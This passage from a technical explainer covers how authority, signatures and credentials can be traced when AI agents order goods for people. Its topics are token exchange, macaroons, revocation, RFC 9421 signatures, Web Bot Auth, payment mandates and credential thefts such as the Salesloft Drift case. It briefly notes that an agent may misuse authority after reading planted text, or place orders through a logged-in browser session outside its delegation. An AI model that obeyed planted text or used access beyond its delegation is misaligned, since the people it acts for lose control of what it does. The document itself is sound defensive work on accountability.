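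Authority should never grow as it passes along the chain. If the employee authorizes 400 cartons, neither agent should be able to authorize 4,000. Under token exchange, the authorization servers are responsible for enforcing this. Schwenkschuster and colleagues tell servers to check that a client isn't asking for more than its existing token allows. But the supplier sees only the last token, so it can't tell whether every server made this check.

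Cryptography can put the limit into the token itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes several systems that do this. One of them, CAPMAS, uses a kind of token called a macaroon. Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute. The issuer has a secret key K and makes the first fingerprint. Each later holder can add a restriction by using the previous fingerprint as the key for the next:

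```
f0 = hash(K,  "token 81")
f1 = hash(f0, "printer paper only")
f2 = hash(f1, "at most 400 cartons")
```

The purchasing agent passes on the text of the token, both restrictions, and f2, but not f0 or f1. The logistics agent can add a third restriction, but it can't remove the limit of 400 because it would need f1, which it can't work out from f2. Whoever has K can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

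The supplier doesn't have K unless it issued the first token, so it would have to ask the issuer. Digital signatures avoid this because anyone with the right public keys can check them. Another system in the survey, AIP, uses signed credentials to bind delegated authority to specific invocations.

All of these methods protect whatever limit someone sets, even if it is wrong. If the purchasing agent misreads the stock sheet and writes "at most 4,000 cartons", the cryptography will protect that limit. CAPMAS chooses permissions by comparing their meaning with the task, and Zhou and Zhang note that this choice may depend on a language model. In that case, the mathematics guarantees only that later agents can't exceed the permissions selected.

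### Withdrawing authority partway along the chain

If the employee cancels the order five minutes after giving the instruction, the logistics firm can stop accepting the purchasing agent's token, but the logistics agent may already have exchanged it for another. Under RFC 8693, an exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. Revoking the first therefore doesn't automatically revoke the second, although a particular system may be built to do so.

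Short token lifetimes limit the damage. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also advise the receiving server not to issue refresh tokens, which software uses to get new access tokens without a new grant. Otherwise, the logistics agent could use a refresh token from the supplier to keep ordering after its own firm had withdrawn its access. If the supplier issues none, the agent has to ask its own firm's server for a new grant, which that server can refuse.

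Revocation would take effect faster if the supplier asked the retailer before each order whether the authority was still valid. Reece objects that this would slow down every request, make the supplier depend on the retailer's servers, and tell the retailer each time someone used the authority. Reece would instead have the supplier keep a signed local copy of revocation information and refuse requests when the copy is too old. The supplier could still accept revoked authority until the next update, so it could allow an hour-old copy for a box of pens but require a newer one for 4,000 cartons.

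DeCock also describes the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, a standard that lets one company's service notify another's immediately when someone revokes a session or changes a credential. This works if the companies have already connected their systems, which the retailer and the supplier haven't.

Revocation gets more complicated when several parties have authorized the same agent. VERA, a system also covered in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats delegations as a graph, with a line from each party to those it has authorized. Revoking a delegation removes one line, and a shared agent stays authorized as long as at least one independent path to it remains. If the retailer's purchasing agent and returns agent both use the logistics agent, revoking the purchasing agent's delegation doesn't disrupt returns. The supplier therefore can't accept an order just because the logistics agent is authorized.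 It needs to know which path the order used, because permission to return paper shouldn't include permission to buy it.

Even perfect revocation can't undo what an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can keep working after the parent agent has changed its plan, and that an agent may repeat a request when it doesn't know whether the first attempt worked. If the supplier's trucks have already left, the employee needs a way to cancel the delivery.

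### Missing and invented links

The logistics firm's server writes the history in the token it issues, so it could leave out the purchasing agent or insert an agent that was never involved. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the acting agent across grants, access tokens and transaction tokens. An actor could therefore disappear without any dishonesty, because two servers record it differently.

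*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats for the history of an actor chain, which differ in how much they disclose. In three of them, each actor signs its own step, and the record commits to all the steps so far. The chain also has an identifier that stays the same throughout. The group submitted the proposal to the IETF as an individual draft in June 2026.

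Signing each step would make it much harder to invent a link, since the logistics firm can't produce the purchasing agent's signature. It would also expose the removal of a link from the middle. But it can't stop the firm from starting a new chain in its own name and never mentioning the retailer. The supplier would receive a short chain with nothing visibly wrong. Companies already do this in ordinary business when they buy something for a client without saying so.

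An intermediary can also name the wrong principal. The logistics agent may have permission to place orders for all forty of its customers, and it could mistakenly charge the paper to the wrong one. Reece therefore wants the supplier to be able to check separately whether the agent may place this kind of order and whether the principal it names is entitled to what the order would use, such as a particular credit account. Giving the agent all of the principal's permissions would avoid the second check, but anyone who took over the agent would have those permissions too.

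### Identities the supplier can't check

A chain of valid signatures is of little use to a supplier that doesn't know whose keys made them. Looking up the keys on the retailer's website doesn't prove that they belong to the real company, and Reece accepts that no software can fully prove it. But Reece says the supplier only has to link keys to each company once. After that, the retailer can sign each new key with the old one, so the supplier can follow the changes.

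For a single order of paper, the supplier may not need any of this. It has an account with the logistics firm, which pays the bills and has its own contract with the retailer. If something goes wrong, the supplier can complain to the firm, and the firm can pursue the retailer. Companies have long traded through chains of contracts like this, but each company depends on the next one's records and cooperation. If the logistics firm goes bankrupt or deletes its logs, the supplier has no record that leads to the retailer. A delegation chain that the supplier could check itself would be more useful in that case, or when the intermediary is an agent that nobody has a contract with.

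### What a valid chain proves

If the supplier receives a complete chain of signed steps and the chain passes every check, the supplier has good evidence that the retailer's systems issued authority to the purchasing agent, that some of this authority reached the logistics agent, and that the order was within the authority the logistics agent received. This evidence would make it hard for the retailer to credibly deny any connection with the order later.

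The chain wouldn't show that the employee wanted 4,000 cartons. If the permission was `orders:create`, the chain is equally valid for 400 and for 4,000. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent to turn its task, usually a sentence in ordinary language, into a list of the permissions it needs, but they leave open how. The employee's sentence is the best evidence of what the retailer wanted, and the tokens in these standards needn't contain it. A chain with a limit of 400 cartons would be more informative, because the supplier would have rejected an order for 4,000.

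A good result also does not show that the agents stayed within their authority. Zhou and Zhang observe that different ways of reaching the same goal can require different permissions. For example, the right amount of paper could arrive on time even though the purchasing agent had sent the retailer's stock figures to an outside forecasting service that nobody had approved.

Reece acknowledges two further limits. An agent can misuse authority it legitimately holds, for instance after reading planted text, which a later section discusses. It may also be able to act without using its delegation. If the purchasing agent runs on the employee's computer, it might find a browser still logged in to the logistics firm and place the order there. The firm's log would then show only the employee, even though the agent had a valid delegation. The retailer can prevent this by running the agent where it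 has no access to anyone's passwords or open sessions.

Asking a person to approve the exact order gets closer to what the person wanted. The logistics firm can't check what happened on the retailer's screen, so a confirmation button shown by the agent isn't enough. DeCock describes an early draft that moves the request for approval from the agent to the service. The logistics firm could refuse any order above 1,000 cartons and return a signed description of it, which the agent can't alter without detection. The authorization server would show this description to the employee and, after approval, issue a token for that order alone. Payment mandates, which the next section covers, apply a similar idea to purchases.

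The employee would have a chance to notice an extra zero added by the purchasing agent, but not one added later by the logistics agent, because the employee would have approved 400 or never received a request at all. Reece therefore wants the approval requirement to be passed along with the authority, so that no agent along the way can remove it. Reece also cautions that a signed approval proves which description the system committed to presenting, not what the person understood. For example, an employee who typed 4,000 by mistake might well approve that number a minute later.

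## What does a signed request prove to a service that has never dealt with the agent?

The methods described so far work best when two companies have exchanged keys or connected their authorization servers in advance. Suppose the logistics agent's usual supplier has run out of paper, so the agent tries the website of a second supplier, where its firm has no account or contract and which has no copy of the firm's keys. The agent can still sign its request and indicate where the supplier can find the public key to check the signature.

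### Signing parts of a request

A web request consists of a method (such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit something), an address, labeled lines called headers, and sometimes a body. In the paper order, the body is the order itself. Proxies may add headers, reorder them or convert the request to another version of HTTP, the protocol for web requests. If the agent signed the raw bytes, these changes would often invalidate the signature even though nothing important had changed.

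Backman, Richer and Sporny, in *HTTP Message Signatures*, therefore let the sender choose which parts to sign. Their text is a published IETF standard, also known as RFC 9421. A signed order to the second supplier might look like this, with the random-looking strings shortened and one long header split over several lines:

```
POST /orders?delivery=standard HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.paper.example
Content-Type: application/json
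Content-Digest: sha-256=:pT5w...:
Signature-Agent: order="https://agents.logistics.example"
Signature-Input: order=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="order")
    ;created=1796471940;expires=1796472000
    ;nonce="k7Qz...";keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: order=:Rb3x...:

{"item": "printer paper", "cartons": 400}
```

The Signature-Input header lists the signed parts. Names that begin with @ refer to parts of the request other than headers. For example, `@authority` is the website's name and `@path` is the page address without anything after the question mark. The standard provides no way to sign the body directly, so the agent puts a hash of the body in the Content-Digest header and signs that header. `order` is only a label that connects the three signature headers.

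To make the signature, the agent writes each part's name and value on a separate line:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": shop.paper.example
"@path": /orders
"content-digest": sha-256=:pT5w...:
"signature-agent";key="order": "https://agents.logistics.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="order")
    ;created=1796471940;expires=1796472000
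    ;nonce="k7Qz...";keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The agent then signs this text, which the standard calls the signature base, with its private key. The last line (again split here) repeats the list of parts and the settings, so nobody can shorten the list or extend the expiry time without invalidating the signature. The supplier rebuilds the signature base from the request it receives, because the agent doesn't send it, and the check fails if the rebuilt text differs by even one character from what the agent signed.

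Three of the settings limit replay. The `created` and `expires` times make this signature valid for one minute, though the supplier may apply a shorter limit because, under the standard, the expiry time is only a hint from the signer. The `nonce` is a one-time value, like the identifier in WIMSE's proof token, so a supplier that remembers it can refuse a second copy of the order even within that minute. The supplier can also send the agent a new nonce and ask for a new signature, which someone with only a copy of the old request can't make.

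Changes on the way to the supplier would have these effects:

| Change by an intermediary | Does the signature still verify? |
|---|---|
| Adds a header, or reorders headers with different names | Yes |
| Converts the request from HTTP/1.1 to HTTP/2 | Yes |
| Changes `delivery=standard` to `delivery=express` | Yes, because `@path` leaves out everything after the question mark |
| Changes 400 to 4,000 in the body only | Yes, but the body no longer matches the digest |
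| Changes 400 to 4,000 and updates the digest | No |
| Compresses the body and updates the digest to match | No |
| Changes POST to GET | No |
| Replaces the website's name with that of an internal server | No, unless the supplier's software knows the original name |

The agent could have protected the delivery speed by signing `@query` as well. Backman and colleagues advise applications to require signatures over as much of the request as possible and recipients to trust only the signed parts. They also warn that checking the signature isn't enough to protect the body. The supplier has to hash the body it received and compare the result with the digest. Otherwise, it could accept an order altered to 4,000 cartons because the signature is still valid.

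Some harmless changes to a request can still break its signature. Many companies have a proxy that forwards requests to an internal server under another name, which breaks a signature over `@authority`. To get around this, WIMSE's version of message signatures includes the intended recipient in the signature's parameters, according to IETF meeting notes.

### Finding a stranger's key

The supplier still needs the agent's public key. Websites now recognize automated visitors mainly by their network addresses or by the User-Agent header, which carries the software's self-reported name. Anyone can copy that header, and the address of a rented cloud machine may identify only the cloud company. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is drafting a replacement based on signatures.

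Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the group's main proposal. (Meunier works at Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, and Major at Google.) The agent adds a Signature-Agent header with the web address of its operator, as in the order above. The operator publishes its public keys in a *key directory* at a fixed location on that site, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. The logistics firm's directory might contain a single key:

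```
{
  "keys": [{
    "kty": "OKP",
    "crv": "Ed25519",
    "kid": "NFcW...",
    "x": "JrQL...",
    "use": "sig"
  }]
}
```

Here `x` is the public key and `kid` is its fingerprint, which matches the `keyid` in the order. The second supplier would check the order as follows:

1. It reads the signature headers, confirms that the signature has the tag `web-bot-auth`, and checks that it covers the required parts and hasn't expired.
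2. It looks for a stored key that has this fingerprint and came from the logistics firm's address.
3. If it has none, it downloads the directory over an encrypted connection. It must not follow redirects, and it should limit the size of the download and the time it takes, because a stranger chose the address.
4. It selects the key with the right fingerprint.
5. It rebuilds the signature base from the request and checks the signature.
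6. It hashes the body and compares the result with the digest.
7. It records the directory's address as the sender's identifier and decides whether to accept the order.

If the directory is offline and the supplier has no stored copy, the supplier can't check the signature. Meunier and Major want recipients to label such a request "unverified", rather than passed or failed, and handle it as they would an unsigned request. They also say that an outage must not erase stored keys, or one broken web server could make an operator's agents unrecognizable everywhere at once.

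In step 2, the supplier has to match both the key and the address. If it searched by fingerprint alone, an attacker could publish a key at `attacker.example`, send a signed request from there, and wait for the supplier to store the key. The attacker could then sign an order with the same key but put the logistics firm's address in the Signature-Agent header. The supplier would recognize the key, accept the signature and attribute the order to the logistics firm. The firm couldn't prevent this by changing its keys, because the supplier would never download the firm's directory.

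Conversely, an attacker could copy someone else's public key into its own directory, a possibility Jonathan Hoyland raised at the working group's November 2025 meeting, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The attacker can't sign with the key, and because the signature covers the Signature-Agent header, it can't put its own address on the logistics firm's requests either. The September 2026 draft also recommends, but doesn't require, that a directory sign its responses with each key it lists to show that it controls them.

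### What the supplier learns

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. When the address is the standard directory location, whoever controls the domain also vouches for the key. The supplier can therefore trace the order to `agents.logistics.example` without having dealt with the firm before. An API key or a private list of trusted issuers wouldn't allow this.

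The supplier can also recognize the firm next time. The firm is identified by its directory's address rather than its key, so it can replace its keys without losing its history. The supplier might raise the firm's order limit if its agents place sensible orders and its bills get paid, or it can block the address if the agents flood the website with requests. But the protocol can't stop a blocked firm from setting up a new address. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognize them.

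A signed order lacks much of what an investigator wants to know. It doesn't identify the retailer or the employee, and the draft leaves out user authentication and delegation. The signature is still valid if the agent misread a stock sheet and ordered 4,000 cartons instead of 400. The operator's identity is also uncertain, because the check doesn't show which person or company owns the domain. Someone could register `agents-logistics.example`, publish a key there and produce signatures that pass every test. To connect the domain to a company, the supplier would need other evidence, such as a contract, a payment or the domain registrar's customer records.

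A signing key that several agents share has the same drawback as a shared API key, so Meunier and Major advise operators to use a separate key and directory for each agent they want to distinguish.

Their draft also allows the Signature-Agent header to point to a key file at any address on a website, which is weaker evidence about the domain. The encrypted connection authenticates the website but not the owner of a particular page. On a platform where customers publish their own pages, a customer could publish a key without the platform owner's knowledge.

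Sometimes two programs sign the same request. For example, the logistics agent might work through a remote browser, which is a web browser that another company runs on its servers. The browser can add a signature that covers the agent's. The supplier then has evidence that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it. Evidence of that would require a delegation.

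### Operators without a website

Many small operators run agents on home computers or short-lived cloud machines and have no website for a key directory. *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) compares two ways for their agents to send signed requests. The platform that runs an agent can sign its requests, but then the supplier sees the platform's name, and the agent loses its identity if its operator moves it elsewhere. Alternatively, a hosting service can publish keys for many operators while each operator keeps its own private key. Singh works on such a service, so the draft is partly an argument for that business.

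With hosting, the supplier has to decide how many senders one directory represents. Singh reports that at least one widely used verification program treats all the keys in a directory as a single agent. If five hundred small firms shared a directory, one misbehaving agent could get them all blocked, and the supplier's log wouldn't show whose agent it was. Singh recommends giving each customer its own subdomain, which works with existing software. The supplier could also treat each combination of directory and key as a separate sender.

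If the agent's operator uses a hosted directory, the supplier can trace the order to a customer of the hosting service, but the service may be the only one that knows who that customer is. An investigator would then have to ask the hosting service too. Singh's draft would require hosts to publish how they check their customers, because some might confirm only that a customer has the private key while others also verify a legal identity. The draft would also let operators appear under pseudonyms, and it does not resolve the conflict between privacy and accountability.

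### A card that describes the agent

A domain name doesn't reveal much about an agent's job. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a small file in which an operator can describe its agent. The card can include:

- a name, a logo and a contact address;
- the location of the agent's keys;
- whether a user's request triggers the agent or it scans websites on its own;
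- its purpose and the content it looks for;
- how many requests to expect.

Almost every field in a card is optional. The logistics firm's card might include a support address and a note that the firm's agent acts on users' requests. The supplier could then email the firm about a strange order before shipping it. A third party can publish a registry, which is a list of links to cards.

The supplier is trying to assess the operator, but the operator writes the card. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that malicious operators may list properties that aren't theirs. The card has a field for a friendly name but none for a company's registered name, and a signature on it would show only who published it.

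### How far a copied signature reaches

The signature on the sample order covers more than Web Bot Auth requires, which is only the website's name or the full address, plus the Signature-Agent header. Meunier and Major acknowledge that a signature over the website's name alone works for any page, method or body on that site until it expires, and they recommend a lifetime of up to 24 hours. Suppose the logistics agent signs this way when it looks up a price, and someone finds the signature in a badly protected log. Until the signature expires, that person could attach it to an order for 4,000 cartons on the same site and pass the signature check.

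The draft doesn't require a digest because most automated requests only fetch pages, and because an agent that uploads data would have to hold all of it before sending any. It doesn't require nonces either. Singh, who also maintains open-source signing and checking software, wrote in July 2026 that none of the verifiers Singh had observed checked nonces. That software limits each signature's validity to 60 seconds by default.

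These minimum rules may be adequate for a website that wants to count visits from a search engine. A supplier that ships goods based on a request needs stricter ones, and both RFC 9421 and the Web Bot Auth draft let it set them. It could refuse any order whose signature doesn't cover the method, the full URL and a digest of the body, or whose nonce it has seen before. It should also keep the whole signed request with the order, because a log entry that reads "signature valid" won't show in a later dispute whether the signature covered the number of cartons.

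Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key, so if someone steals the signing key, the logistics firm can only remove it from the directory and wait for other companies' stored copies of the directory to expire. The draft's sample directory lets recipients keep a copy for a day, but Singh recommends allowing only minutes for hosted directories.

### The state of the drafts

The working group is behind schedule. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the plan approved in October 2025 was to submit specifications for authentication and for describing agents in April 2026, and operational advice in August. But the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft as its own only on September 1, 2026, about four months after a finished version was due. The card was still an individual proposal in June.

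Some early discussion was about whether the group had defined the problem. In the November 2025 minutes, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell push back on the documents and ask for use cases first. Campbell also suggests mutual TLS as a less demanding method.

The group's charter covers websites intended mainly for people. An agent that orders through the supplier's online shop is in scope, but one that uses the supplier's API isn't. Messages between the purchasing agent and the logistics agent are also out of scope. RFC 9421 itself works for any of these, although the companies would have to agree on their own way to find keys.

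### Signing what the buyer authorized

The logistics agent's signature doesn't show the second supplier that anyone agreed to pay for the paper. Payment schemes for agents add a signed statement of what the buyer authorized. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, these statements are *mandates*. The first version has three:

- A *cart mandate* is for purchases that the buyer approves on the spot. The seller signs the exact cart, including the goods and the price, and the buyer then approves and signs it, typically with a key stored on the buyer's device.
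- An *intent mandate* is for purchases that the agent makes later, while the buyer is away. The buyer signs limits in advance, such as what the agent may buy and until when. The mandate also contains the agent's restatement of the request in ordinary language.
- A *payment mandate* gives the card network and the bank evidence that an agent took part, and shows whether the buyer was present.

If the employee had signed a cart for 400 cartons, neither agent could change the quantity to 4,000 without invalidating the signature. An intent mandate with a limit of 400 would give the supplier grounds to refuse the larger order. The agent's restatement of the request could also show an investigator how the agent understood it before buying anything.

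The supplier still has to know whose key signed the mandate. Google's first version relied on manually maintained lists of trusted participants, so a stranger would have had to get onto a list first. A mandate also doesn't establish that the retailer allowed this employee to spend its money. That depends on the retailer's own rules, as with a company credit card.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on RFC 9421 and Web Bot Auth, but Visa vets the agents and makes their public keys available to merchants. An approved agent signs its requests with a tag that distinguishes browsing from paying, and it can attach signed information about the customer and the payment. The merchant learns that Visa has approved the agent, which a directory published by the agent's operator couldn't show.

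In Visa's protocol, the agent signs with its key, so the signatures are evidence of what the agent reported about its customer. In AP2, the main evidence is the buyer's signature. For the paper order, AP2 would be more useful for finding out whether the employee had approved 4,000 cartons, and Visa's protocol for finding out whose agent had asked for them.

### Who signs and who checks

Companies began using Web Bot Auth well before the working group adopted a draft. OpenAI started signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Cloudflare started verifying such signatures for its customers' websites the same year. Those customers therefore don't have to write verification software, but their logs may contain only Cloudflare's verdict and not the evidence behind it.

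The early start has left incompatible versions in use. Singh reported in July 2026 that at least one major verifier accepted only an older form of the Signature-Agent header, and advised agents to keep sending that form for the time being. The September draft requires the newer form, so an agent that follows the draft could fail the check at many websites until that verifier changes its software.

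Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature, but they give no figure. The share of automated traffic that is signed would be hard to measure. A company can count the valid signatures it receives, but it would also have to estimate how many unsigned requests came from software, and a missing signature isn't evidence of whether a person or software sent the request. Any percentage would depend on how accurate that estimate was and on which websites the company served.

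## What can identity still show when credentials are stolen or the agent is misled?

The checks described so far assume that only the right program can use a credential and that the program is doing what its principal wants. A thief who copies a credential defeats the first assumption, and someone who gives an agent misleading text may defeat the second. In both cases, the supplier's log could look the same as it does after an honest order.

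### Four ways to lose track of who used a credential

Suppose the supplier ships 4,000 cartons, and its log contains a valid credential in the logistics agent's name. At least four failures could have produced that entry.

| Failure | How it might happen in the paper order | Link that breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Copied bearer token | A thief finds the agent's token in a log file and places the order from another computer | Credential to workload, because the program that received the token isn't the one that used it |
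| Compromised machine | An intruder on the logistics firm's server gets the agent's own key to sign an order | Workload to agent run, because the right workload signed but no genuine run of the agent chose to order |
| Stolen issuer key | A thief copies the key that signs the firm's workload credentials and makes a new one in the agent's name | Credential to workload, for every name in the trust domain |
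| Shared credential | A dozen agents use one API key, and one of them places the order | Credential to workload, because any of the twelve could have used the key |

A remedy for one of these failures may not help with another. For example, a short expiry time limits how long a copied token works, but someone with the issuer's key can issue a new token with any expiry time.

### How credentials leak

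*Credential harvesting* means collecting passwords, keys or tokens that belong to others, from exposed files or compromised systems. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent identity, warns that people often leave API keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Developers give long-lived keys even to agents that run only briefly, because this is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. An API key also tends to give access to everything a service offers, so a thief gets more access than the agent needed.

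Criminals also steal credentials with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and tokens from an infected computer. They collect the results in files called logs. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes AI session tokens and API keys in these logs. A website issues a session token after a person has logged in, so a thief who replays it skips the login and any second factor, such as a code sent to a phone.

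Services that store keys for many customers are attractive targets. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, reported that a breach of its Console service may have exposed AI provider keys belonging to 1.4% of its users (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). The breach wasn't isolated. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running language models on someone else's account.

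LLM-jacking also breaks the link between an agent run and its operator. If a thief runs an agent with a stolen model key, the model vendor records every call under the victim's account. An investigator who persuades the vendor to search its logs could find the right session but get the victim's name instead of the thief's.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The best-documented theft of delegated credentials involved Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales records and support requests. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

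Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. According to The Record, Mandiant found that an intruder had access to a Salesloft account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google and Mandiant report that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The exports began by August 8, continued until at least August 18, and didn't require any flaw in Salesforce. The intruder then searched the data for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords. The researchers consider finding credentials the main purpose of the thefts. They later found that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email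 in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 organizations potentially affected by the Salesloft Drift attacks. That is not a count of confirmed thefts, since at least one target, the identity company Okta, blocked the attempt. When CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that they were affected.

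Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline from its own logs, with times in UTC:

- **August 12, 22:14.** The intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the Drift integration's credential and lists the types of data it contains.
- **August 13 and 14.** The intruder studies how Cloudflare organizes its support cases, counts accounts and users, and checks how many requests Salesforce allows.
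- **August 16, 19:28.** After almost 48 hours without activity, the intruder counts the support cases.
- **August 17, 11:11.** The intruder logs in from a new network address and exports the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds.
- **August 17, 11:15.** The intruder deletes the export job.

Deleting the job removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. It then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers may paste into support requests. It replaced all 104 and found no sign of misuse.

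The stolen token was genuine, so investigators couldn't detect the theft from the token itself and relied on the circumstances of its use. Larsen and colleagues published the User-Agent headers involved, including `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0`, and a list of network addresses, most of them exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They also told customers to look for unusual activity by the Drift connection and to review the queries it had run.

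Some of these clues are weaker than others. For example, `python-requests/2.32.4` is the default header of a programming library that many legitimate scripts use.

Investigators traced the attack from the victims to Drift, and then to an intruder whom nobody had publicly identified. Google tracks the intruder as UNC6395 and Cloudflare as GRUB1, but both names are labels for a pattern of activity.

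Other intruders have since used the same method. In late 2025, tokens stolen from Gainsight, another business software company, gave thieves access to its customers' Salesforce accounts. In June 2026, an intruder breached Klue, which sells business intelligence. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the intruder got in through an old credential, took OAuth tokens and used them to impersonate Klue in customers' Salesforce accounts. At least five cybersecurity companies were among the victims.

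### What a short lifetime buys

A short-lived token gives a thief less time to use it. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, covered in the next section, suggests how much an automated attacker can do in that time. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is an average of 163 actions an hour over about 108 hours.

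| Time left on a stolen token | Actions at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | about 3,900 |
| 1 hour | about 163 |
| 5 minutes | about 14 |
| 1 minute | about 3 |

These averages are only a rough guide, since some hours would have been much busier than others. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), and they didn't all depend on one token. But a thief may need only one success. Cloudflare's intruder took the support cases in a single export, so a token with four minutes left would have been enough for that step.

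A one-hour limit on access tokens would still have made the Cloudflare theft harder, because the intruder spread it over five days and would have needed a new token for each visit. The limit doesn't help if the thief can renew the token, and The Hacker News reports that the intruder also took refresh tokens, which make that possible. Refresh tokens therefore need their own protection, such as requiring the program that presents one to also prove its identity.

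Companies must also retire tokens for services they no longer use. The security company Zscaler stopped using Drift in July 2025, for unrelated reasons, but gave itself until the end of August to retire its token so it could check that nothing still depended on it. In mid-August, the intruder used the token to take data on many of Zscaler's customers.

Short token lifetimes help investigators too. If the logistics firm issued a token at 14:00 and a thief used it at 14:40, the theft happened within those 40 minutes, and the firm can focus on who had access then. With an API key in use for two years, the firm may have to consider everyone who could have read it in that time.

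### Tying a token to a key

A sender-constrained token is useless to a thief who copies only the token. OAuth has two common ways to make one. With mutual TLS, the authorization server ties the token to the program's certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection opened with that certificate. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the program makes a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The program signs a small proof for each request that contains the method, the address and the time. This proof resembles the WIMSE proof token but works with ordinary OAuth access tokens.

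David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that DPoP could have prevented the central problem in the Drift case. Okta sells software that supports DPoP, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Whether Bradbury is right depends on where Drift would have kept its private keys. The intruder was inside Drift's cloud environment and could have copied both the keys and the tokens if they were stored together. If Drift had used a service that signs requests without releasing the keys, the intruder would have had to make each proof through Drift's own systems, where Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing. Salesforce would also have had to require the proofs.

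A simpler check protected Okta. It had set Salesforce to accept the Drift token only from certain network addresses, and the intruder connected from elsewhere. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that both vendors had published the addresses their software used, so other customers could have set up the same rule. Bradbury concedes that this is laborious because it needs information from every vendor, and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) adds that many online services don't offer the setting. Like a badly stored key, an address check might not have stopped an intruder who sent requests from Drift's own machines.

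### When the intruder is on the machine

If an intruder takes over the server that runs the logistics agent, tying tokens to keys no longer helps, because the intruder can use the agent's key. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping private keys in hardware, such as a security chip, where possible. The chip signs what the software sends it but doesn't release the key.

Keeping the signing key in a chip prevents an intruder from copying it but not from misusing it. While the intruder controls the agent's software, it can send the chip an order for 4,000 cartons and get a valid signature. Once the firm removes the intruder from the server, the intruder can no longer sign, whereas someone with a copy of the key could keep signing from anywhere until other companies stopped accepting it. An intruder could also save signed proofs to use later, but a supplier can prevent this by sending a new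 one-time value to be signed with each request.

Hardware keys also narrow an investigator's search. If the key couldn't have left the server, whoever made the signature must have used that server, so any evidence of how they did it will be there or in connected systems. That evidence might include a login at an odd hour or an unfamiliar process, unless the intruder erased it.

An attacker can misuse a workload without fully controlling it. Salowey and colleagues give the example of a flaw that lets an attacker choose the requests a workload sends while the rest of the program works normally. They recommend giving each workload only the permissions it needs. If the logistics agent can order at most 1,000 cartons at a time, an attacker who uses its key is held to the same limit.

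### A stolen issuer key

The most damaging key to have stolen is the one that signs other credentials. A thief with the retailer's issuing key can invent a purchasing agent, give it its own key pair and set its credential to expire in a year. DPoP and mutual TLS don't prevent this, because the thief has the private key that matches the forged credential.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US government agencies, responds to attacks on major cloud companies in which intruders stole or forged identity tokens. It recommends limiting what each signing key can be used to vouch for and how long the key stays in use. The time limit depends partly on whether the key serves more than one customer. The draft also recommends requiring tokens to specify which service they are for and what they permit.

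Someone who steals the retailer's key can fill in a token's fields as they like, so the limits must also exist outside the token. The logistics firm could accept that key only for orders from purchasing agents. A thief could then forge an order for paper, but could not pose as an administrator and change where the retailer's refunds go.

Salowey and colleagues want identity servers to log each credential they issue, which can help expose forgeries. If the thief copied the key but didn't alter the log, the forged credential will have no entry. The logistics firm could send the retailer the identifier of the credential behind a suspicious order, and a missing entry would be strong evidence of forgery. This works only if the firm kept the identifier and the retailer kept a complete log.

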